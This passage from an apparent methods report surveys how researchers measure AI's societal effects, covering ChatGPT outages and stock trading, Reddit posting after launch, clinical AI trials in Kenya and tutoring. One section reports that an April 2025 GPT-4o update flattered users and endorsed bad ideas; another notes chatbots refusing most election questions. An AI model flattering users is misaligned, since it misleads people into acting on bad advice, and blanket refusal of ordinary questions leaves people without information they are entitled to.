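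Comparing companies within Italy avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the share prices of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed companies. National events don't distort this comparison if they affect both groups equally. However, share prices reflect what investors expect, so the gap could come from fear of a long ban or stricter future rules, and four weeks without ChatGPT may have done less damage than 9% suggests.

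### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

An outage cuts off access in every country, so researchers compare the hours of the outage with the same hours on other days. Stock markets suit this design because exchanges record the exact time of every trade.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found a significant fall in American share trading during ChatGPT outages. The study used eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading did not fall markedly until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average trading volume, while Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts it at roughly 6%. Both articles come from the university where the study was done,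 and neither explains the difference.

A later study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026), covers only private investors. It used 21 full outages from 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with American trading hours and lasted between 16 and 390 minutes. It compared each stock's trading in each five-minute period of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days. Trading volume fell by 5.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%. The interval is wide despite 1.6 million observations because they come from only 21 outages, and other events on those days affected thousands of stocks at once.

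Outages would be a poor natural experiment if busy markets caused them, for instance by overloading ChatGPT. Xiaoxue He could identify the cause of 11 outages from OpenAI's incident reports, and none was plausibly connected to the stock market. Leaving out days with major economic announcements hardly changed the result.

The study also includes a placebo test that dates each outage a day early. The test found no significant effect on the volume or number of trades, but this is only partly reassuring. Both estimates were negative, at 1.34 and 1.64 times their standard errors. If they were as precise as the main estimates, they would correspond to falls of about 3% and 4%, more than half the size of the main estimates.

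Both studies found that prices fluctuated less and moved less in response to trades when ChatGPT was down, but they explain this differently. Cheng, Lin and Zhao attribute it to fewer well-informed trades, and conclude that ChatGPT makes share prices reflect companies' real value better in the long run. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT gives many people similar ideas, so they make the same mistakes at the same time. In support, Xiaoxue He's study found that price movements after heavy selling by private investors tended to reverse within days, but less so when the selling happened during an outage. The outages are evidence that ChatGPT affects trading, but they do not settle whether it makes prices more accurate. The answer also matters to people who never use ChatGPT, because they trade at the same prices.

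### Reddit and Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 gave much of the world access at once. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated the launch's effect on how often people ask strangers for advice online by comparing types of community instead of countries. They chose 26 Reddit communities where a chatbot could often answer the question, such as legal advice and computer problems, and compared them with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos.

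They compared the six months after the launch with the same calendar months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with an interval from a 3.4% fall to a 14% rise. They did the same for communities that offer emotional support and for those where people ask questions out of curiosity. Then they repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect:

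| Type of community | Change at ChatGPT's launch | Average at 66 placebo dates | Range at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | +5.1% | −0.4% | −12% to +10% |
| Emotional support | −1.8% | +11% | −17% to +27% |
| Curiosity | −18.3% | −18% | −25% to −10% |

The curiosity communities show why placebo dates matter. They had been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the hobby communities since long before ChatGPT existed. Their 18.3% fall is therefore weak evidence that people took such questions to ChatGPT, even though that explanation is plausible and the fall is highly significant by the usual test.

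Posts in the emotional support communities had been growing by about 11% a year relative to the hobby communities, and this growth stopped around the launch. Subtracting the earlier trend, as for the curiosity communities, gives an estimated reduction of about 11%, but the placebo estimates vary so much that a change of this size could easily have occurred without ChatGPT.

For the advice communities, the placebo average is close to zero, which supports the main comparison. But the estimates at individual placebo dates ranged from a 12% fall to a 10% rise without ChatGPT, so the claim that the data rule out any fall above 3.4% is probably too strong. The placebo estimates had a standard deviation of 0.062 on the logarithmic scale, compared with a standard error of 0.043 for the main result. Using the larger number would widen the interval to run from roughly a 7% fall to a 19% rise, though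 this check is rough because the 66 periods overlap. Even the wider interval would exclude the 8.3% fall that an earlier study reported for Reddit advice communities.

Steady totals could still hide a fall in human posting if AI-written posts filled the gap. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore ran a detector on 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25. They did not label any post as AI-written. Instead, they compared changes in the average detector score, so that any constant bias cancelled out. The average score fell in every type of community, but by 0.053 less in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. Posts that they had GPT-4o write for comparison scored 2.48 higher than human posts on average, so the extra share of AI posts in the advice communities, relative to the hobby communities, is

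0.053 / 2.48 = 2.1 percentage points

With posts from a newer model that is harder to detect, the same calculation gives 3.4 points. The extra share would have to reach about 5.1 points for the 8.3% fall to be compatible with the results. The estimates are below this threshold, but the intervals for three of the four models extend above it. A second test, on 223,775 comments, found no extra AI text in replies to advice posts, but the detectors could not reliably recognise comments by two of the four models. The method would also miss an equal increase in AI text in both types of community.

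The first six months may be too early to see people's habits change. By 2024–25, posts in the advice communities had risen by 24% relative to the hobby communities, but Ibrahim and Zaki do not interpret this as an effect of ChatGPT. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and launched AI Overviews in May, and both could have changed how many people reached Reddit from search. AI may also have written some of the additional posts. Because the comparison spans several years, the earlier data allowed only one placebo date.

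Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, seems to have changed much more. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by 25% relative to other websites, including Russian and Chinese ones whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki object that the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that affected only Stack Overflow. Their placebo tests used Reddit data, so they cannot show whether this happened. Finding out would require running the same tests on Stack Overflow and its comparison sites.

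Both results could be correct. Stack Overflow has strict rules about what people may ask, so programmers who aren't sure their question is allowed have more reason to turn to a chatbot than they would on Reddit. Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since a study that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers. The estimates also depend on the choice of analysis. Ibrahim and Zaki report that another team estimated a 2.6% fall on Stack Overflow in a 2023 conference paper and 14% in the 2026 journal version.

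### Using old browsing habits to predict who adopts ChatGPT

After a launch, researchers may also want to know how the tool affects the people who adopt it, but comparing adopters with everyone else brings back confounding. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, give the example of someone who loses a job, starts using ChatGPT to write cover letters, and spends more time on job websites. The job loss caused both changes, but a simple comparison would make the extra browsing look like an effect of ChatGPT.

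Researchers can use an instrumental variable, which is something that makes people more or less likely to adopt the tool but has no other connection with the outcome. Blank and colleagues built one from browsing habits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For each household in a metered panel, they calculated the share of browsing time spent on websites, such as Wikipedia and homework sites, where ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five main activities. They related this share to changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024 in 42,886 households, comparing those of similar age and income in the same area.

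A household whose score was about 2.7 times as high (one unit on a logarithmic scale) was 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Its leisure browsing rose by 0.029 more on a logarithmic scale, or about 3%. If the habits affected leisure browsing only by leading people to ChatGPT, those 1.9 points must account for the whole difference:

effect of adopting ChatGPT = 0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5

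The same division turned the effect of availability into the effect on the exposed in the basic-income experiment, but here old habits take the place of random assignment. The unrounded figure, 1.512, means that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5. This estimate applies only to households that adopted ChatGPT because of their habits.

The result is valid only if several conditions hold:

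- The habits must predict adoption strongly. Researchers can measure this with a statistic called F, which should exceed 10 by a common rule of thumb. Here it was 104.
- Households with different habits must have been on course for the same change in leisure browsing without ChatGPT.
- The habits must affect leisure browsing only through the adoption that the study records.
- The habits must not have put anyone off using ChatGPT.

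Blank and colleagues tested the second condition on 2022 data and found no significant difference in trends between households with high and low scores. The gap in leisure browsing opened mostly in 2024, when adoption was rising fastest. These results are encouraging, but they cannot rule out that the households diverged later for other reasons. A family with a teenager might have used homework sites heavily in 2021 and 2022, then used the same computer for games after the teenager left school in 2023. The researchers adjusted for broad types of website, which may remove only part of this problem.

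The third condition is doubtful because the panel recorded only home computers. The same habits may have led people to use ChatGPT on their phones or to see more AI Overviews. The study would then count some exposed households as unexposed. If the habits raised AI use by 3.8 points instead of 1.9, the effect of adoption would be half as large on the logarithmic scale, so adoption would multiply leisure browsing by about 2.1 instead of 4.5.

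Even a small violation matters, because dividing by 0.019 multiplies any error by 53. If the habits raised leisure browsing by 1% for reasons unrelated to AI, the calculation would wrongly show that ChatGPT raised it by about 70%. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 18 times as much leisure browsing.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Blank and colleagues argue that ChatGPT speeds up productive tasks and frees time for leisure. But time spent on productive websites did not change, while total browsing rose to about 3.5 times its previous level, so most of the extra time would have to come from outside the recorded browsing. In late 2024, ChatGPT took up only 0.4% of all browsing time. Since 16.3% of households had ever used it, that is roughly 2.5% of those households' browsing time. They also conclude that ChatGPT made productive online tasks about twice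 as efficient, but they calculate this from the same estimates.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A model update can change what people receive without changing whether they use AI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users excessively and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. It changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

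Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT each week, and anyone who talked to the default model in those days could have received the new version. Many users noticed and posted absurd examples online, but someone who was told their business plan was brilliant may simply have believed it. No published study seems to have estimated how the update affected users' decisions, relationships or health.

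OpenAI could have made the best comparison before the launch, when it tested the update on a small random group of users. The company said these users seemed to like the new version. If it had followed these users and those still on the old version for longer, and asked both groups about decisions they made after seeking advice, it could have estimated some of the harm. Once the update had reached everyone, OpenAI could still have compared people who used GPT-4o with people who had chosen another model, before and after the change. It could also have followed the same people's conversations over time, as METR did around a model release at another company. But OpenAI could rarely have told from the logs whether someone acted on the advice.

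Outsiders could have asked people to donate their chat histories and answer a survey. If one user in ten asks for personal advice in a given four-day period, 1,000 donors would include only about 100 who did so during the update. Researchers could compare the advice those people received then with what they received in earlier weeks, but with 100 people they could detect only large effects on their lives. The histories might not show which version answered, because both were called GPT-4o.

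An outside study would therefore need more from OpenAI than the dates of the rollout:

- the share of users on each version, hour by hour, for free and paid accounts and for each country
- a label on every answer showing the exact model version and instructions behind it
- the dates of other changes to ChatGPT, such as new memory features or the release of the o3 model on 16 April

Even announced changes can be hard to date. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) uses the dates of OpenAI's model releases and price cuts in 2023 and 2024. The researchers could not find a complete list, so they compiled one from company posts and technology news. Outsiders cannot do this for updates that the company does not announce.

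### Checking a study of a sudden change

Placebo tests are most useful with many dates. For the outage study, researchers could draw 1,000 random sets of 21 periods without outages, at similar times of day, and analyse each set as if ChatGPT had been down. If 30 of the sets showed a fall in trading at least as large as the real one, a fall of that size would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Studies of a launch have fewer independent dates. Most of the 66 periods in the Reddit study overlap heavily, and Ibrahim and Zaki treat only five of them as nearly independent. By chance alone, the real estimate would be larger than the estimates from all five about one time in six.

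Placebo dates reveal existing trends and ordinary noise, but not another event that happened at the same time as the real change. A failure at a cloud computing company could take down both a chatbot and a trading website. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, checks for this in an analysis of software that trades automatically on blockchains. People released fewer new trading programs during AI outages, and adjusting for cloud failures on the same day did not change the result. Releases of other blockchain software did not fall noticeably, which is evidence against a general disruption.

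Substitution matters more now than in 2023 because people have more chatbots to choose from. If everyone switched to Gemini or Claude within a minute of a ChatGPT outage, the outage might have no effect on trading even if AI use had a large effect on it. A metered panel could show how many people switch. Outages that hit several chatbots at once would help too, but they are hard to identify from public records. Xiaoxue He tried to repeat the analysis for Gemini and Claude and found that neither had a complete public history of incidents.

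A short interruption may also only delay what people were going to do. *AIDA* found that releases of new trading programs fell in the first days of a disruption and rebounded on the third day. Someone who measured only the first day would count delayed work as lost work. Researchers can check for this by following people after access returns and by testing whether the effect grows with the length of the outage.

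Neither check shows what years of exposure do. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it, and programmers still remembered how to work without it. A ban today might do more damage because people have lost some of those skills, or less because other tools are available. Losing AI after years of use also differs from never having had it. A programmer might write 10% less code during a ban than in the week before, even if ChatGPT had not raised their output above what it would have been had they kept practising without it.

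## Measuring effects that reach people through someone else's use of AI

When a doctor consults an AI tool, the patient may see only a doctor typing. Researchers can still measure the effect on patients by randomising which doctors have access to the tool, then comparing outcomes for the patients of doctors with and without it.

### Randomising professionals instead of clients

Suppose a chain of clinics gives an AI tool to a random half of its doctors. Comparing the patients of doctors with and without the tool measures the effect of making it available. Hidden exposure helps this comparison, because patients who don't know which doctors have the tool can't choose a doctor on that basis.

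Researchers could instead switch the tool on for a random half of each doctor's patients. But doctors who learn something from the AI on Monday may apply what they learned on Tuesday to a patient in the group without AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that this design gives biased results when professionals change with experience, for example by trusting the tool too much or starting to ignore its alerts. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

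When there are too few professionals to randomise, researchers can randomise the cases they handle instead. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studied a university course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. Randomising the teaching assistants would have left groups of five and six. The study instead randomised the students' submissions, so that a teaching assistant saw an AI draft of feedback for some answers and not for others. Teaching assistants gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often when they had a draft, and students rated it about as useful as feedback written without one. But if the drafts also taught them to write better feedback on their own, this comparison would miss that improvement.

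### Counting professionals, not clients

Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes because the doctor treats them according to the same habits. Ninety patients of one doctor therefore tell researchers less than 90 patients of 90 different doctors. The design effect measures how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of clients per professional, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between professionals. For example, ρ is 0 if it makes no difference which doctor treats a patient, and 1 if all patients of the same doctor have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of clients by the design effect gives the number of independent clients that would provide the same precision.

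With 90 patients per doctor and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45. A trial with 100 such doctors has 9,000 patients, but they are worth only about 1,650. An analyst who treated them as independent would report a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be. Recruiting more doctors helps much more than recruiting more patients per doctor:

| Doctors | Patients per doctor | Total patients | Design effect | Independent patients they are worth |
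|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,000 | 5.45 | 1,650 |
| 100 | 900 | 90,000 | 45.95 | 1,960 |
| 200 | 45 | 9,000 | 3.20 | 2,810 |
| 200 | 90 | 18,000 | 5.45 | 3,300 |

The value of ρ depends on the outcome. A doctor's habits may strongly affect whether a patient gets an antibiotic, but recovery depends more on the illness.

### AI advice at Penda Health's clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, treat most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for moderate concerns, and a red light for serious ones, which the clinician must acknowledge.

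From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 of these visits.

In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI and 35% without, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Adjusting for the grouping of visits by clinician hardly changed these two results, but a 10% reduction in test-ordering errors was no longer statistically significant.

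These results include the effect of a lot of coaching. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians who had the AI tool, and told each clinician how they ranked at resolving alerts. A clinic that introduced the tool without this support might see a smaller benefit.

The reviewers also judged only what clinicians had written down, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes. Some of the apparent reduction in errors could therefore come from better record-keeping. Two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would by chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

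Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached just under 40% of them. Of these, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. A rough 95% interval for the difference, before allowing for grouping by clinician, runs from 1.1 percentage points lower in the AI group to 0.1 points higher, so the study could not show whether patients benefited.

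Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of their care. Of the patients given medication that the reviewers considered inappropriate, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients stay when they get the medicine they want, whether or not they need it. If researchers counted every visit to another clinic as a failure, they might reward unnecessary prescriptions.

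The study included only patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on their records. An ethics committee decided that the study needed no separate consent.

### Better notes without measurably healthier patients

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after that rollout ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

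Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the true effect is probably between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

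The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planners assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.0056. Studying rarer outcomes such as hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better on their own, which leaves little room for better decisions to change the outcome.

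Earlier experience with the tool may also have made its benefit look smaller. Many control clinicians had probably used AI Consult during the first study or in an older version available since 2024. Among clinicians with the tool in that study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests they were learning to avoid mistakes. If they kept those skills, the trial compared AI users with colleagues who had already learned from it. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring such lasting effects by giving some professionals AI throughout, giving others none, and starting or stopping access for the rest at different dates.

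The exposure was less hidden than in the first study. Patients learned from the consent process that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not whether their own clinician had it, and they never saw its screen. Their average satisfaction was the same in both groups.

Expert reviewers again preferred the records of clinicians with AI, with about 70% higher odds of agreeing more strongly that the diagnosis and treatment plan were appropriate. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better care. At two clinics in Nigeria, 21 health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after AI feedback. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using the AI's advice, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

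The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes rated the revised plans higher, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed no significant increase in the detection of malaria, anaemia or urinary infections. The Nigerian health workers had less training than physicians and used a different tool, so these results do not prove that the fall in errors at Penda was only in the records. But a record can become more complete and consistent without describing the patient more accurately.

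### Tutors with an AI assistant

In teaching, researchers can often measure the outcome within an hour. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) randomised access to an AI assistant among tutors who taught mathematics by chat to American schoolchildren. The assistant suggested replies to the tutors, who could edit or ignore them, and the children never saw the assistant. Between March and May 2024, 783 tutors held 4,136 sessions with 1,013 students.

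Students passed the short test at the end of the session 66% of the time if their tutor had the assistant and 62% if not. Tutors used it in only 29% of the sessions where they had it, so the effect in those sessions was about 4 / 0.29 = 14 points, assuming access made no difference when tutors didn't use it. Access helped students of the lowest-rated tutors most, raising their pass rate by 9 points. Students rated their sessions and tutors no differently, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement.

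The published margins of error account for repeated sessions between the same student and tutor, but not for similarities among all of a tutor's students. We can use the design effect to check how much this matters. The average tutor held about 5.3 sessions, so if ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 1 + 4.3 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2. The interval would be about 10% wider, and the 4-point gain would still be significant.

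A bigger limitation is that students switched between tutors with and without the assistant. This hardly matters for a test taken at the end of a session, but it makes the comparison less clear for effects that build up over months. Wang and colleagues found no significant gain in end-of-year test scores. They calculate that confirming the gain they expect from a full year of tutoring would take about 16,000 students, each assigned to one kind of tutor for the whole year.

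### Two-stage randomisation

Professionals who work together may also affect each other's clients. One Penda clinician who had AI reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI", and Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians may have shared ideas. If colleagues without AI improve too, comparing clinicians within a clinic understates the benefit. There is some evidence against this in the first study, where the tool also ran for clinicians who could not see its alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red alert stayed at 45–50%.

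Spillover can also do harm. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without, though the later trial found 11 minutes in both groups. If clinicians with AI see fewer patients, their colleagues may have to see more patients and rush their visits.

Two-stage randomisation measures both kinds of spillover. Researchers first randomly choose which clinics get AI at all. Within those clinics, they then give it to a random half of the staff. The comparison that reveals spillover is between patients of staff without AI in the two kinds of clinic. These invented numbers show the share of patients who get an unnecessary antibiotic in two scenarios:

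| Invented example | Colleagues learn from AI users | Colleagues have to rush |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics without AI | 40% | 40% |
| Mixed clinics, staff without AI | 36% | 44% |
| Mixed clinics, staff with AI | 30% | 38% |
| Mixed clinics, average of both halves | 33% | 41% |

An ordinary trial would include only the mixed clinics, and in both scenarios it would find that AI reduces unnecessary antibiotics by 6 points. Comparing these clinics with the clinics without AI shows that prescribing by colleagues who didn't use AI improved by 4 points in the first scenario and worsened by 4 in the second. Introducing AI to half the staff therefore lowered the clinic's average rate of unnecessary antibiotics by 7 points in the first scenario and raised it by 1 in the second. In the second scenario, relying on the ordinary trial would have meant recommending a tool that left patients slightly worse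 off overall.

This design needs many clinics, because it measures spillover by comparing clinics, so each clinic counts as one unit. Suppose researchers observe 200 patients of staff without AI in each clinic, and ρ between clinics is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02 ≈ 5. Detecting a fall from 40% to 36% with the usual 80% chance would take almost 60 clinics of each kind, but Penda's network has 16. Penda's clinicians also work at more than one clinic, so they could carry what they learned from AI into clinics without it.

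Researchers may also want to include clinics where all staff get AI, since results from giving it to half of them may not hold when everyone has it. The same approach works outside workplaces. A university could offer an AI tool to half the students in some halls of residence and to nobody in others, then survey the students without it.

### AI's favourite words in human speech

AI's influence could also spread through ordinary conversation if people who use it pick up its vocabulary and pass it on to others. Changes in written vocabulary can't show this, because AI may have written the text, so researchers have studied speech instead.

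Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since expanded the data in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024) to 824,634 English-language podcast episodes, published up to April 2026. They had ChatGPT's models edit human texts, almost all written before its release, to find out which words the models use more often than the human writers did. For each of these words, they built a synthetic control, as in the petition study, from words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do. They excluded close synonyms because ChatGPT may have changed how often people use those too.

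In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% higher than expected (interval 22% to 63%) 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It was about 9% higher in a sample of podcasts on all subjects and slightly lower than expected in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common relative to their controls, but the evidence was strong for only 13 of them.

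"Delve" then became less common from mid-2024, and in recent months its use in science and technology podcasts was 15% below the expected level. By then many people knew it as an AI word, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Twenty AI-associated words became about 23% more common on average, while 87 synonyms rose by a statistically insignificant 3%. The absolute change is small. "Delve" went from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, or about one extra use per 700,000 words.

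This result may look more certain than it is, because the analysis treats each use of a word as independent, but one host who becomes fond of "delve" can say it hundreds of times. Lex Fridman's podcast alone supplied more than a quarter of all the words. Yakura and colleagues used far more podcasts, and their result hardly changed when they removed the ones that used "delve" most.

An existing trend could also explain the increase. Anderson and colleagues chose words that had already risen sharply in writing since 2022, and some of these may have been gaining popularity for other reasons. Comparing two periods cannot show whether the rise began before ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues ran placebo tests at 28 earlier dates and found no similar acceleration in the words that ChatGPT uses unusually often.

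It is harder to rule out that podcasters were reading prepared AI text. Yakura and colleagues kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, and used software to detect signs of spontaneous speech, such as hesitations and corrections. The software agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time. But it examined only the middle of each episode, while the transcripts appear to cover whole episodes, which average 54 minutes. If a host reads an AI-written introduction promising to "delve into" a topic, the word could be counted as spontaneous speech.

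An experiment by the same team shows that people can pick up a chatbot's words and use them in unscripted speech. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time, and only 3% had noticed anything about its choice of words. The experiment does not show whether the habit lasts longer than a few minutes.

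The podcasts also don't show how the words reached the speakers. A host may have picked up "delve" from using ChatGPT, from reading AI-written articles, or from a guest who uses it. To find out whether people pass these words on, researchers could record conversations in a two-stage experiment and check whether people without AI start using the words when their friends have AI.

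## What AI companies could share, and what stands in the way

Outsiders studying AI Overviews have had to guess how many searches in each country produced one, and a study of the flattering version of GPT-4o would need to know who received it and when. Google and OpenAI have this information in their records. AI companies could fill many such gaps without releasing any conversations, although some of the most useful data would require access to what individual people wrote.

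### Dates of rollouts, outages and model changes

A public list of changes would help with every before-and-after comparison. It would give each change's start time, model version and share of users affected in each country, but nothing about individual users.

Companies publish parts of such a list in release notes and on status pages, but they leave out many changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* gives an example from 2025. In September, the Berlin research and advocacy group searched Google for information about the German government and easily got AI Overviews, several of which named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. Some weeks later, political searches produced fewer summaries. AlgorithmWatch couldn't tell whether Google had reacted to the group's complaint to the German regulator or had another reason. If Google had shared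 the date of the change and the affected topics, researchers could have used it as a natural experiment and measured whether people visited more news sites afterwards.

Competitors might learn from the list how a company tests its products. Publishing it three months late would remove much of that advantage and would hardly hurt researchers, whose studies usually take longer than three months.

### Results from holdout groups

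A holdout group lets a company measure the effect of making a feature available. The company could report the results in a few lines, giving the number of users in each group, the average outcome in each, and the margin of error. Averages over thousands of users reveal almost nothing about any one of them. Yet large platforms rarely publish such results. The public knows about The Washington Post's search test and the shopping platform's seven experiments because researchers wrote papers about them.

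If companies choose which results to publish, they can mislead people without falsifying anything. Suppose a company tests 40 features that have no effect. About one of them will appear to have a statistically significant benefit, because chance alone puts the whole 95% confidence interval on the favourable side of zero in 2.5% of such tests. Companies could avoid this bias by registering each test before it starts, as drug companies do with clinical trials, and publishing the result whatever it is.

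### Counts by region, week and topic

Researchers can send a chatbot questions and check its answers, but that doesn't show how many people ask those questions. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, points out that a prompt producing a harmful answer 1% of the time could be a serious risk if millions of people use it, while a worse answer to a question nobody asks does little damage. Marsh proposes a public query tool for AI modelled on Google Trends, which shows how interest in a search term varies over time and between regions.

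The idea came from research on three German state elections in September 2024. Marsh and AlgorithmWatch asked Microsoft, Google and OpenAI how often people used certain election-related terms in prompts to their chatbots. The researchers had no legal right to the data at the time. Google expressed interest, but AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* names Microsoft as the one company that worked with the researchers.

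Microsoft supplied monthly counts for specific keywords, and separate counts for the four days around each election. Election prompts rose from 2,000–4,000 per state in August to over 6,000 in September. After a similar request about the 2025 federal election, Marsh found that far more prompts mentioned the far-right AfD than any other party.

Even such rough counts make a new estimate possible. AlgorithmWatch had tested Microsoft's Copilot with hundreds of election questions, so it knew how often the chatbot refused to answer and how often it made mistakes. We can combine this with Microsoft's count:

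wrong answers = prompts × share answered × share of answers with errors

After AlgorithmWatch reported its early findings, Copilot blocked about 80% of the test questions. Between 5% and 10% of its answers contained clear factual errors. For 6,000 prompts per state, that gives 60 (6,000 × 0.20 × 0.05) to 120 wrong answers. But Copilot blocked questions about parties and candidates less often, in some cases only 2% of the time. If all 6,000 prompts had been of that kind, Copilot would have given about 290 to 590 wrong answers. Microsoft's data didn't show what people had asked, so the researchers could not narrow this range.

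The same calculation shows how an error rate alone can mislead. When AlgorithmWatch queried Google's Gemini through the API, 45% of its answers were inaccurate before the first two elections and 60% before the third. But the ordinary Gemini chatbot refused nearly all election questions, so few voters could have seen those errors.

AlgorithmWatch says it had mostly "one shot" at requesting the right data from Microsoft. With a public tool, researchers could use one result to ask a better question. But to support calculations like the one above, the tool would have to give absolute numbers, whereas Google Trends only gives relative interest on a scale from 0 to 100.

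Some substitutes already exist. OpenAI publishes the shares of different uses, and Southern reports that about one in five consumer messages now seeks information. That category is too broad to show how many people in Saxony asked when to vote. *Google launches global study of millions of AI chats* (Nitzberg, 2026) describes Google's own usage study, ATLAS, but Marsh notes that Google has no public dashboard like OpenAI's. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* compares countries by visits to chatbot websites, which shows little about what people ask there.

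Rutgers University comes closest to Marsh's idea, and it does so without any company data. On its website, anyone can type a question such as "What do students ask at night?" and get an answer based on published totals. Its weekly trends show questions about schoolwork falling by half over the winter break. But the figures cover 65,689 adults, an average of about 1,300 per American state, which is too few to follow a rare topic from week to week.

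### How much noise privacy requires

Counts can expose people when the groups are small. If one person in a village asked about bankruptcy last week, neighbours might guess who it was. Differential privacy, a method of adding random noise to published figures, limits this risk. The standard version for counts adds noise with a standard deviation of

1.41 × k / ε

Here k is the largest number of times one person can appear across all the published counts, and ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, including any one person's data can make a published result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without that data. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise.

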